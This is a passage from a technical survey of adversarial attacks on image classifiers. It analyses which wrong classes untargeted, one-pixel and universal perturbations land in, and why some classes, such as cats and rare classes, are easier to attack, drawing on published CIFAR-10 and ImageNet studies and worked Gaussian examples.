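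The DeepFool figures are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. For both ResNets, they are all multiples of 1/76, so they may come from as few as 76 images. With that many images, the 65.79% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, which still leaves it well above FGSM's 41.10%. In the AlexNet row, the four ranks total 94.68% instead of the published 97.14%. Li and colleagues do not give a perturbation size limit for FGSM. Since even ResNet-50 often misclassified the original images, an attack could change a wrong label to the right one.

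Li and colleagues mainly wanted to guess an image's original prediction from its landing class alone. They used half of the 36,500 validation images to learn which original classes led to which landing classes, and tested their guesses on the other half. On ResNet-50, the first guess was right for 16.30% of the FGSM images and 18.68% of the DeepFool images. With five guesses, the rates were 37.70% and 44.48%. When FGSM aimed at a random target, the first guess was right 0.31% of the time, which is about chance. On MNIST, which has only ten classes, the first guess was right for 40.15% of FGSM images, compared with 11.11% by chance. Images of the same class therefore tend to share landing classes.

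The original class became harder to recover when the attack had to produce a confident wrong label. On AlexNet, requiring a probability above 0.9 for the landing class cut the rate of correct first guesses from 15.80% to 8.29%. Li and colleagues think the attack cannot reach such confidence in its usual landing class and moves to another. If so, a class that leads early in an attack does not always stay ahead. But they measured only how often the guesses were right and did not track individual images between classes.

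### How much depends on the attack

Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021), in *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, ran 16 untargeted gradient attacks on ImageNet, including versions of FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, against VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet. Each attack used the same 1,000 images, which all four networks had labelled correctly. The L-infinity versions of FGSM and PGD had a limit of 8/255. Of the 64,000 results, 52.2% landed in the runner-up class, 21.4% in the classes ranked third to fifth and 21.6% further down, while the remaining 4.7% of attacks failed.

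Jung and colleagues concluded that the class an altered image lands in depends more on the network than on the attack. Many of the 16 attacks often produced the same label for a given image and network, while labels varied more across the four networks when the image and attack were held fixed. One photograph of jeans was an exception, since the networks labeled 63 of its 64 altered versions "miniskirt" and the other "hoopskirt".

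This comparison probably understates the influence of the attack, because several of the 16 attacks were similar. On MobileNet, two versions of the basic iterative method with different size limits gave the same label for 973 of the 1,000 images. The lowest agreement was 274 images, on VGG-16, between FGSM and an attack that starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original.

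The attacks also differ in how far they push the original label down the ranking. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, tested several attacks on 10,000 correctly labelled ImageNet images and four networks, from CaffeNet to ResNet-152. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel value by up to 10 out of 255. DeepFool almost always swapped the top two labels and never pushed the original label below third place, while PGD often pushed it far down the list. FGSM and PGD also landed more often than DeepFool in classes unrelated in meaning to the original.

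These results are compatible with Jung and colleagues' conclusion. The network determines which class is the runner-up for an image, while the attack affects how often the image is misclassified as that class.

### Similar classes on ImageNet

If a classifier's second choice for a photograph of a beagle is usually another dog, most untargeted attacks on beagle photographs will change the label to another dog. Ozbulak and colleagues measured this in 2021 using ImageNet's category tree. They altered images to fool one network and kept those that also fooled another. They used seven networks, including two vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

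Ozbulak and colleagues used PGD, with a limit of 38/255, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which searches for a small change that gives the wrong class a clear lead. They aimed both attacks at a chosen class on the first network, and call the result untargeted if a second network gave a wrong label other than the chosen class. The large PGD limit helped them collect enough images that fooled a second network, 289,244 in all.

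Of these, 71.1% landed in the second network's top five classes for the original image, though a count in the paper's text works out to 75%. The rate was 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for CW. The next table shows how often the attack landed in a class from the same collection as the source class. The chance column gives the share that would stay in the collection if every wrong class were equally likely.

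| Collection | Classes | Same collection | By chance | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Arachnids | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% | 62.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

The advantage of large collections explains only a small part of these rates. Attacked images of arachnids stayed within the arachnid collection more than half the time, although it has only nine classes. Attacked images of mechanisms almost never landed in another mechanism class, but 63.8% still landed in the classifier's top five. The classifier's own ranking therefore predicted the landing class even when the category tree didn't help.

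### Pairs of classes on CIFAR-10

With only ten classes, the same tendency appears as pairs of classes that are mistaken for each other. Hou and colleagues found this with cats and dogs. Under a 20-step PGD attack, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labeled almost half of the dog images as cats. They call such classes *hard-class pairs* and describe each as a "virtual target" of the other.

Hou and colleagues explain this by tracing the probabilities that weight the sum in the loss gradient to the network's last layer. This layer holds one list of weights for each class, which they treat as the class's prototype. A class's logit is the dot product of its prototype and the features the network computes from the image. The prototypes in their network had nearly equal lengths, so a wrong class's influence depends mainly on the angle between its prototype and the image's features, and a hard class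 is one with a small angle.

So a hard class, by this definition, is much the same thing as a class that already ranks high for the image. Hou and colleagues attribute the pairs to "semantic similarity", but what they measure is closeness inside the network. A plot of 1,000 images by their features shows cats and dogs next to each other. (They use the pairs to reweight adversarial training.)

Adversarial training does not remove the pairs. *Exploring misclassifications of robust neural networks to enhance adversarial attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2023) studied 19 CIFAR-10 models that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The attack was APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with a margin-based loss and a limit of 8/255. All 19 models resisted it on 3,298 of the 10,000 test images, and all 19 failed on 2,423. Much of the set on which all 19 failed consisted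 of birds, cats, deer and dogs.

The average attack confusion matrix of the 19 models was largely symmetric and had only a few large entries. These were for cats and dogs, cars and trucks, planes and ships, deer and frogs, and deer and birds. Schwinn and colleagues point out that the last three pairs often share a background.

The matrices for larger datasets had similar gaps. Only 17% of the entries for CIFAR-100 were above zero. For ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the figure was 1.4%, about a fifth of the 7.2% maximum possible with the number of test images.

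The choice of loss affected these results. Schwinn and colleagues designed their own loss, Jitter, which adds random noise to the classifier's output. Attacks using Jitter reached more combinations of source and landing class than attacks using the other losses, with an average increase of 36% over cross-entropy and 155% over the margin-based loss. The matrices described above come from the margin-based loss, so cross-entropy would probably have filled more of their cells.

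### One-pixel heat maps

The attacks so far could all change many pixels. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes just one, which can take any colour. The attack needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It starts with 400 random combinations of position and colour, repeatedly mixes them to make new candidates, and keeps a new candidate if it works better than the one it came from.

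Su and colleagues attacked three small networks (AllConv, NiN and VGG16) on a noisy version of CIFAR-10. For each network, they took 500 images and attacked each image nine times, targeting a different wrong class each time. At least one of the nine attacks succeeded for 64% to 73% of the images. On the standard CIFAR-10 test set, attacks with no target class succeeded for 23% to 35% of the images.

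Su and colleagues drew a heat map for each network, with a square for each combination of source and landing class. Cats became dogs far more easily than they became cars. The maps were roughly symmetric, but on NiN it was easy to turn ships into other classes and hard to turn other classes into ships. On AllConv, attacks from and to deer were unbalanced. On the standard test set, ships often became planes but planes seldom became ships. These exceptions differed between networks, so the researchers thought an attacker would find them hard to exploit.

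In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the one-pixel attack on the same three types of network, which they trained themselves. Their targeted and untargeted heat maps had similar patterns. The hard-to-reach class again depended on the network: birds for AllConv, trucks for NiN and ships for VGG-16. In Su and colleagues' NiN it was ships, so the hard-to-reach class can differ between two networks of the same type.

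Some of these exceptions may be noise. Wang and colleagues' untargeted attack on AllConv succeeded on 12.8% of 500 images, which leaves only 64 successes to spread over 90 squares. The noisy CIFAR-10 maps from 2017 are more reliable because they draw on roughly 800 to 1,000 successes per network.

"Approximately symmetric" is also a loose description. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), a comparison of human and machine vision, uses a measure that would make it precise. If $C_0$ is the confusion matrix without its diagonal, the measure is

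$$A = \frac{\lVert C_0 - C_0^{T} \rVert_F}{\lVert C_0 \rVert_F}$$

where $C_0^{T}$ is the matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. A perfectly symmetric matrix scores 0. A matrix in which every confusion runs one way scores 1.41. The invented matrix of cats, dogs and trucks scores 0.72, mostly because of the 45-point difference between cats and dogs.

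Averaging can also hide one-way pairs. If the asymmetry involves ships on one network and deer on another, a mean over 19 networks will look more symmetric than the individual matrices. The symmetry Schwinn and colleagues found in their average therefore doesn't rule out one-way pairs in single models.

### Similarity, boundaries and the model

Similarity between classes explains much of where untargeted attacks land. Visual similarity is a better guide than shared category, which works for dogs and birds but fails for mechanisms. Mopuri and colleagues describe a DeepFool attack that changed a classifier's prediction from brain coral to jackfruit. The two are far apart in the category tree but share a bumpy texture, and jackfruit was already the classifier's second choice before the attack. Likewise, a prediction of yurt changed to alp, which has a similar outline and often the same sky and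 landscape around it.

Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the object's appearance matters. Most of the vulnerable pairs remained when the attack could change only a pixel in the foreground, but they no longer stood out when it was limited to the background. Fewer attacks succeeded on the background, though, which makes any pattern there harder to see.

Visual similarity is hard to measure independently of the classifier. Mopuri and colleagues compared the last-layer weights of each pair of classes, which largely reflects how similar the classes are to the classifier itself. A match between this measure and the classes where attacks land is therefore partly a result of how similarity is measured. However, the similarities were largely consistent across their four networks, typically varying by about 0.02 on a scale where 95% of pairs score below 0.1. This suggests that the similarities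 come mostly from the images and labels, which all four networks shared.

Similarity cannot explain one-way pairs, because it is the same in both directions. Su and colleagues suggest that the shape of the boundaries is responsible. If the region for "ship" is long and thin, most ship images are close to its edge, so a small change can move them out, but images of other classes are seldom moved in. A class with a wide region would have many images far from any boundary, and these would be hard to attack.

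This is plausible, but neither one-pixel study measured the regions. DeepFool or a similar attack could be used to compare the average distance from ship images to the plane boundary with the average distance from plane images to the ship boundary. If the explanation is right, the first distance should be shorter in networks that classify attacked ships as planes, and the difference should disappear in networks without that exception.

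Visual similarity explains the pairs that recur across networks, such as cats and dogs. One-way pairs vary even between networks of the same type, which suggests that they depend on the boundaries each network happened to learn. The choice of attack also affects how closely the results follow the network's ranking of classes.

On CIFAR-10, the wrong class that images are assigned to depends on their source class, so no single class has to attract errors from the whole dataset. A perturbation applied to all images more often produces one dominant label, such as "window screen" in *Almost for Free*.

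### Results from 2025

The counts of landing ranks above come from networks available by 2021. The newest designs among them are the two vision transformers tested by Ozbulak and colleagues, who report that their main findings held for every network, including the transformers. More recent work addresses the question less directly.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) confirms the CIFAR-10 pattern for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD, although ResNet-18 is an older network. Errors were much more common among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs than between these animals and vehicles.

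Some evidence suggests that transformers differ from convolutional networks in which classes an attack can reach. The targeted attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, which adds the same perturbation to every image, seldom produced the label "road" on a ResNet. With that label, it succeeded at most 26.5% of the time on four other convolutional networks, but 93.1% and 87.1% of the time on two transformers, ViT and Swin. These are targeted results for a shared perturbation, so they don't show where an untargeted attack on a single image would land. But they are a reason not to assume that untargeted attacks land on the same classes in transformers as in convolutional networks.

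Zhang and colleagues found a single dominant landing class in aerial images, but not when they made the same comparison on ordinary photographs. They attribute the difference to the many strongly correlated colour bands in the aerial images.

*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) tests how well label meanings predict vulnerability. It uses language models to pick the most and least similar target for each ImageNet class, then runs five attacks on three types of network. The paper reports that this method worked well for choosing targets, and that testers can estimate some of a network's weaknesses before running an attack. The result supports a link between similarity and ease of attack, but because the attacks were targeted, it doesn't show that untargeted attacks land on the same classes.

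### Whether a similar label does less harm

Confusing two breeds of dog seems less serious than confusing a dog with a fire truck, and several papers account for this in their attacks or measurements. Mopuri and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the similarity in meaning between the old and new labels is below a threshold. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 groups and designs its attack to leave the original group. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) requires the new label to fall outside the original label's broader category. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses a sliding scale, rating a classifier as less robust if it confuses an English foxhound with a fire truck than if it confuses the foxhound with an Irish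 wolfhound.

Such rules can change results greatly. Of the 53,294 altered canine images in Ozbulak and colleagues' study, only 8,205 were classified outside the canine collection, so an attack on dogs would lose 85% of its successes, while one on mechanisms would lose almost none. Comparisons between source classes would then depend heavily on how finely the dataset divides each category.

Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these errors "plausible misclassifications" and question whether they should count as adversarial successes. Some images are ambiguous. Those that fooled all 19 of Schwinn and colleagues' models included a seaplane labelled as a ship and a golf cart labelled as a truck. But Ozbulak and colleagues used only images that all seven of their networks had labelled correctly, so the attack did cause the errors, even if they were understandable.

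The category tree is also a poor guide to harm. A stop sign and a speed-limit sign are close in both category and appearance, but a car that confuses them may cause a crash. Misclassifying brain coral as jackfruit is a severe error in meaning, but it would matter little in most uses. Grouping classes by task would make more sense. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* mentions one such grouping, which divides scene labels into private and non-private places. Only errors that cross between the two groups matter for privacy.

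A high untargeted success rate is weak evidence that an attacker can reach a distant label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) provides more information by running a targeted attack towards every wrong class (or a random sample of 100 on ImageNet) and reporting results for the easiest class, the hardest class and one picked at random. An untargeted attack that lands in the runner-up class is roughly comparable to the easiest case. The hardest case shows whether the attack can also reach a distant label, such as changing "dog" to "fire engine".

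## Why some source classes are easier to attack

Some source classes are easier to attack because more of their images lie close to a decision boundary. This can happen because the images in a class vary a lot, because they resemble those of another class, or because the classifier saw few examples of the class in training. Adversarial training also moves the boundaries and protects some classes much better than others.

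### Spread around a boundary

Suppose a classifier labels a number "A" if it is below 0 and "B" if it is above 0. Class A's values are normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.5, and class B's with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Both means are equally far from 0, but B's values are four times as spread out. Without an attack, the classifier mislabels 0.003% of A and 15.9% of B. An attack that shifts every value by 1 towards the threshold raises these errors to 2.3% and 30.9%.

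For a class whose centre is a distance $d$ from the threshold, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error after a shift of $s$ is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d-s}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. Half of B's 30.9% consists of errors that the classifier made before the attack. Counting only values that it had right to begin with, the attack succeeds on 2.3% of A and 17.8% of B.

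B's disadvantage depends on the size of the attack. A shift of 2 moves the centre of each class to the threshold, so the classifier is wrong on half of each class. A shift of 3 makes it wrong on 97.7% of A but only 69.1% of B, because more of B's values started over 3 from the threshold.

Moving the threshold reduces one class's errors and increases the other's. The table shows the errors with and without a shift of 1. The average assumes that both classes are equally common.

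| Threshold | A, no attack | B, no attack | A, attacked | B, attacked | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.90 | 1.4% | 7.4% | 42.1% | 17.1% | 29.6% |
| −0.60 | 0.3% | 9.7% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| −0.12 | 0.01% | 14.5% | 3.9% | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| 0 | 0.003% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 30.9% | 16.6% |

A threshold of −0.60 makes the two classes equally easy to attack, but it raises the average error under attack to 21.2% (from 16.6% at a threshold of 0).

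Without an attack, a threshold of −0.90 gives the lowest average error, so ordinary training would choose it. Under attack, the best threshold is −0.12, so adversarial training would aim for that instead. The attack moves the two centres to −1 and 1, where a threshold of −0.90 would cut through the middle of A. Moving the threshold into B causes fewer errors because B's values are thinly spread.

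Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, for linear classifiers and two equally common classes with normal distributions of unequal width. Adversarial training lowers the compact class's error on unattacked data and raises the wide class's. In the example, A's error falls from 1.4% to 0.01% and B's rises from 7.4% to 14.5%.

Moving the boundary also changes which class is easier to attack. At −0.90 the attack does more damage to the compact class, and at −0.12 it does more damage to the wide one. A class's vulnerability therefore depends on where the classifier puts the boundary, and not only on how widely the class is spread.

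### Measurements on balanced datasets

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so class frequency cannot explain why some of its classes are easier to attack than others. Tian et al. (2021) ran five attacks, two of them black-box, on networks trained with four versions of adversarial training. Cats were the easiest class to attack and cars the hardest in all 20 combinations of attack and training. Under FGSM, a network trained with the standard version classified 81.2% of cars and 41.5% of cats correctly. Under PGD, a stronger attack, accuracy was 9.6 points lower for cars, at 71.6%, and 16.2 points lower for cats, at 25.3%.

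The differences between classes seem to come mainly from the images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* compared how accuracy varied between classes in different networks. The cosine similarity between any two networks' patterns was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay made almost no difference. Agreement was weaker on MNIST, at 0.64 between two small networks. These comparisons used unattacked images. The paper also found that cats were the most vulnerable class under attack, while dogs were the most vulnerable under most natural corruptions, such as frost or pixelation.

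Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, found a similar pattern without running an attack. Their method scales a network's outputs to between 0 and 1 and measures the true class's lead over the highest other class. Multiplying this lead by about 1.25 gives a lower bound on the L2 change needed to alter the label, and a class's score is the average of this bound over its images. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs in the other four. Cars had the highest score in ten. On ImageNet, two of five networks had at least one class with a score of 0.000. Most of the networks date from 2021 or earlier.

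### How adversarial training widens the gap

Xu and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The table gives its error rates on four classes, with a PGD limit of 8/255.

| Training and test | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
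| Ordinary training, PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

On unattacked images, the gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points. Under attack, it grew from zero to 48.4 points, but it started at zero only because the ordinary network misclassified every image under PGD.

Adversarial training made every class harder to attack. It cut the error under PGD by 65.7 points for cars but only 17.3 for cats, so cats became a better target relative to cars.

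The Gaussian example explains only some of this. In that example, adversarial training reduces the compact class's error on unattacked data, but here all four classes got worse. Xu and colleagues prove that a wider gap need not come from lower overall accuracy alone, because adversarial training can also tilt the boundary against one class. The CIFAR-10 figures are less clear. The cat error was 6.3 times the car error after ordinary training and 5.7 times after adversarial training, so the two grew roughly in proportion, but the ratio of dog error to ship error rose from 2.9 to 4.2.

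Tian and colleagues found larger accuracy gaps between the best and worst class after adversarial training on all six of their datasets. The gap rose from 10.8 to 52.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 5.5 to 37.1 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 68 to 78 on ImageNet. However, they compared accuracy on unattacked images after ordinary training with accuracy under attack after adversarial training, so some of the increase may come from the attack rather than the training. Xu and colleagues' figures for unattacked images are better evidence about the effect of training.

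It is also unclear whether the gap keeps growing as robust networks improve. Shah and colleagues report that networks with higher average scores have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. The gaps ranged from 0.11, in a network with an average score of 0.105, to 0.43, in one with an average of 0.488. But a network with an average as low as 0.105 has little room for a large gap. Shah and colleagues also calculate a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, and by that measure the relationship is reversed. The five networks with the highest average scores had the five lowest coefficients.

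### Similar classes

In the formula above, a class is easy to attack if $\sigma$ is large or $d$ is small. If B's centre were at 4 instead of 2, with the threshold still at 0, its error under attack would drop from 30.9% to 6.7%.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *DAFA* that for real images the distance between classes matters more than the spread within them. They trained robust classifiers on cats and four other CIFAR-10 classes. Cats had the lowest accuracy of the five classes when the other four were animals, and the highest when the other four were not. The cat images were the same both times, so their variety alone cannot explain why cats are difficult.

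Lee and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell birds from one other class. The farther the other class was from birds, the higher the accuracy on birds and the smaller the accuracy gap between the two classes. Deer were closest to birds, followed by horses and then trucks. In classifiers trained on all ten classes, the classes that were farther from the others on average had higher accuracy under attack. The variance within a class showed no clear relationship with its accuracy under attack.

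This last comparison covers only ten classes. Its distances also come from a trained classifier, which is likely to place classes close together if it confuses them. The experiment with cats avoids that problem because it changes only the other classes.

Tian and colleagues tested the effect of similarity between classes using 200 cat images that PGD had made their network classify as dogs. They retrained the network without any dog images, and 119 of the 200 cat images then resisted the attack. The other 81 were still vulnerable, so many cats were also close enough to another class for the attack to succeed.

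Backgrounds can also make classes similar. Tian and colleagues gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour. After adversarial training, attacks made the network mistake digits for others with the same background, even when their shapes differed. In CIFAR-10, the cats that best resisted attack had plain white backgrounds. When all 1,000 test cats were put on white backgrounds, 141 more withstood an attack, but the network classified only 32 more correctly without one. Some of the cats' vulnerability therefore comes from their backgrounds.

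### Temperature-PGD

A class can also look more robust than it is if the attack works poorly on its images. Tian and colleagues noticed that their robust networks spread probability fairly evenly across classes when shown images of animals, especially cats and deer. PGD sometimes failed on such images because it had no clear direction to follow.

The loss gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. When these probabilities are nearly equal, the attack moves towards an average of all the wrong classes, which may not be the quickest way to any of them. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) analysed the extreme case, in which the logits are so close that all classes have about the same probability. The attack's direction in the network's final feature space then depends only on the true class and stays the same at every step, so PGD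 becomes little better than a one-step attack.

Temperature-PGD, which Tian and colleagues introduced, divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The attack otherwise works like ordinary PGD, and the network is unchanged. A temperature below 1 increases the differences between probabilities. Suppose "dog" has the highest logit of the wrong classes, 0.2 above "deer". Ordinary PGD gives dog 1.2 times the weight of deer. With $1/T = 5$ the ratio rises to 2.7, and with $1/T = 50$ it is about 22,000, so the attack concentrates almost entirely on dog.

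Tian and colleagues tried $1/T$ values of 2, 5, 10 and 50 and reported the best for each network. The table shows accuracy under ordinary PGD and then under Temperature-PGD. TRADES, MART and HE are variants of adversarial training.

| Training | 1/T | All classes | Cat | Deer | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 52.1%, 51.8% | 25.3%, 25.2% | 36.7%, 33.9% | 71.6%, 72.0% |
| TRADES | 5 | 56.3%, 54.6% | 29.4%, 26.2% | 40.6%, 35.6% | 80.6%, 80.0% |
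| MART | 5 | 58.2%, 54.3% | 35.4%, 26.3% | 37.7%, 27.5% | 78.0%, 77.1% |
| HE | 50 | 60.7%, 50.4% | 34.5%, 17.6% | 47.9%, 23.0% | 79.3%, 71.8% |

The HE network had the most even probabilities, and Temperature-PGD roughly halved its accuracy on cats and deer. The standard network's probabilities were already more sharply peaked, and switching from ordinary PGD to Temperature-PGD made little difference. The attack's loss doesn't single out any class, but the attack does more damage to cats and deer because they were more vulnerable than ordinary PGD had shown.

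A lower temperature does not always help. Wu and colleagues multiplied a network's logits by different constants and found that PGD became weaker when the logits were much smaller or much larger. With very large logits, the gradient vanishes. The scale did not affect AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks. Comparisons between classes that rely on PGD alone can therefore be misleading when networks differ in how confident they are.

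### Classes that attract errors

All these measurements concern how often an attack moves images out of a class. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, argue that a class is also vulnerable if the classifier often mistakes other images for it. They measure this with the Class False Positive Score:

$$\mathrm{CFPS}(c) = \frac{\text{images of other classes labelled } c}{\text{all misclassified images}}$$

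Under attack, this is simply the share of errors that land in class $c$. With ten classes, the average score is always 0.1.

Medi and colleagues calculated the score for six robust CIFAR-10 networks, including one based on DINOv2, a large vision model from 2023. Birds, deer and dogs had low accuracy even without an attack, but their scores were low too, so the networks seldom mistook other images for them. Planes and cats had the highest scores. Under a 20-step PGD attack, deer had the lowest accuracy, and the networks labeled a large share of the misclassified images from other classes as cats.

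A targeted attack on one ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, succeeded more often when the target was "cat" than when it was "deer". An attacker who wants to change an image's label would therefore do well to start with an image of a deer, while one who wants to produce a chosen label would find "cat" an easier target than "deer".

A class's own error and its false positive score can move in opposite directions, because a classifier that predicts a class more often gets more of that class right but also mislabels more inputs from other classes as that class. In the one-dimensional example with the threshold at 0, the attack makes the classifier wrong on 30.9% of B, and only 7% of all errors are inputs wrongly labeled B. Moving the threshold to −0.90 lowers B's error to 17.1% but raises the share of errors wrongly labeled B to 71%.

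This may be why Medi and colleagues found that deer had the lowest accuracy under attack, while other studies found that cats did. Medi and colleagues' networks may have predicted "cat" more readily. They suggest that cat images vary so much that the region for "cat" has a complicated shape, with boundaries close to images of many other classes. They did not test this explanation, and all their results come from CIFAR-10.

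### Unequal class frequencies

When some classes are rare in the training data, the decision boundary tends to lie too close to them. For example, suppose two classes are centred at 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the class at 2 is ten times as common. The common class's error rate then counts ten times as much towards the average error, so the threshold that minimises the average error is closer to the rare class.

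A linear classifier expresses this through its bias term. It computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is the bias, and predicts the common class if the result is positive. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, proved that for two normally distributed classes with equal spread and opposite centres, the sign of $b$ shows which class has the higher error. If the centres are at $\theta$ and $-\theta$ and $w$ has length 1, the errors are

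$$\Phi\left(-\frac{w\cdot\theta + b}{\sigma}\right) \text{ for the common class and } \Phi\left(-\frac{w\cdot\theta - b}{\sigma}\right) \text{ for the rare class}$$

A positive $b$ therefore hurts the rare class and helps the common one. An attack reduces $w\cdot\theta$ by the same amount in both formulas, so the rule also holds under attack. It applies to any training objective.

The rule depends on the two classes having equal spread. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0 gives a bias of zero, yet the errors under attack were 2.3% and 30.9%. A bias of zero therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment if one class is inherently harder. The paper then uses class-specific perturbation sizes in training to bring the bias back to zero.

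Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, derived the rare class's error for the same kind of classifier with and without adversarial training. With centres $\pm\eta$, a standard deviation of 1 and a common class that is $r$ times as frequent, the best bias in one dimension is $\ln r / 2\eta$ for ordinary training and $\ln r / 2(\eta - \epsilon)$ for adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore increases the bias. For $\eta = 2$, $r = 10$ and an attack of size 1, the bias doubles from 0.58 to 1.15, with these effects on the errors:

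| Training | Rare, no attack | Common, no attack | Rare, attacked | Common, attacked | Overall, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 0.5% | 33.6% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| Adversarial | 19.8% | 0.1% | 56.0% | 1.6% | 6.5% |

Adversarial training lowers the overall error under attack but leaves the rare class easier to attack than ordinary training does. Cho and colleagues also observed this in networks trained on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which class sizes fall steadily from common to rare. When perturbations were limited to 2/255, ordinarily trained networks resisted attack better on the rare classes than adversarially trained ones, but did far worse overall.

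The loss of accuracy without an attack can be even larger. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* gives an example with four strong features and 48 weak ones, where an attack can reverse only the weak ones. One class is about seven times as common as the other. An ordinary linear classifier uses all 52 features and is wrong on less than 0.1% of each class. The best robust classifier ignores the weak features and is wrong on half of the rare class even when there is no attack.

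Real networks also show large gaps between classes. Cho and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on data in which the most common class had 50 times as many images as the rarest. Under PGD, the network classified 29.3% of all test images correctly, but only 1.0% of those in the rarest class. Much of this gap existed without an attack, when the network classified 52.7% of all test images and 12.7% of the rarest class correctly. But the attack removed over 90% of the correct answers for the rarest class and less than half of those overall.

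*Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training* (2023) found that models trained on long-tailed data classify most attacked images as common classes. When an attack can turn a rare-class image into a common one within a few steps, *Adversarial Examples for Good* (2022) treats that image as a guide to where the decision boundary is badly placed.

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) studied how class frequency affects attacks that transfer from one network to another. They trained 72 networks on two-class tasks, such as telling men from women, and reduced one class from 50% to 20% of the training images. The test images were evenly split. When men made up 20% of the target network's training images, attacks that made it classify men as women worked regardless of the class balance used to train the attacker's network. Making the target network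 classify women as men was very difficult. Images from the rare class also needed smaller perturbations.

Alecci and colleagues created the imbalance by removing images, so the rare class had 875 training images instead of 3,500. Some of its vulnerability may therefore come from having too few examples rather than from being outnumbered. Long-tailed datasets usually have the same problem.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the bias is only part of the explanation in deep networks. They lowered each class's logit in an adversarially trained network according to how common the class was, without further training. Accuracy on unattacked images rose from 62.3% to 74.3%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 28.2% to 30.5%. The adjustment corrected many ordinary errors, but most of the corrected images were still close enough to a boundary for an attack to succeed.

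## Why shared and learned perturbations favour a few labels

An attack that computes a new change for each image can make a classifier label a cat "dog" and a ship "plane". A *universal perturbation* is one fixed change added to every image, so it cannot be tailored to each one. An attacker can also train a filter or a neural network once and then apply it to any image. In both cases, the attacker chooses one set of parameters for its average effect over many images. This favours changes that push most images towards the same class, even if few of the images started close to it.

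### What sharing changes

Suppose images from 100 classes each have a runner-up class at a distance of 1, and the 100 directions to these runners-up are perpendicular to one another. Another class, "screen", lies at a distance of 2 from every image, in a single direction perpendicular to the other 100. With an L2 limit of 2, an attack computed separately for each image moves it into its runner-up class, so the errors spread over up to 100 classes.

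To reach the runners-up of $n$ source classes at once, a shared perturbation has to combine their directions, which takes a length of $\sqrt{n}$. A limit of 2 is therefore enough for only four of the 100 classes. If the attacker instead uses the whole limit in the direction of "screen", every image reaches that boundary. The best shared perturbation therefore causes errors in all 100 classes, and every misclassified image is labelled "screen". With a limit of 1.5, "screen" would be out of reach, and the best shared perturbation would cause errors in two classes.

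The loss gradient leads to the same place. For a perturbation $v$ and $m$ images, the gradient of the average cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j\neq y_i} p_j(x_i+v)\,\big(\nabla z_j-\nabla z_{y_i}\big)$$

If the images push $v$ towards different classes in unrelated directions, each direction appears in only a few of the $m$ terms, and averaging shrinks it. A direction that raises the same class's logit on most images keeps its full size. Once $v$ has moved in that direction, the class's probability is higher on all of those images, which gives the class even more weight in the next step.

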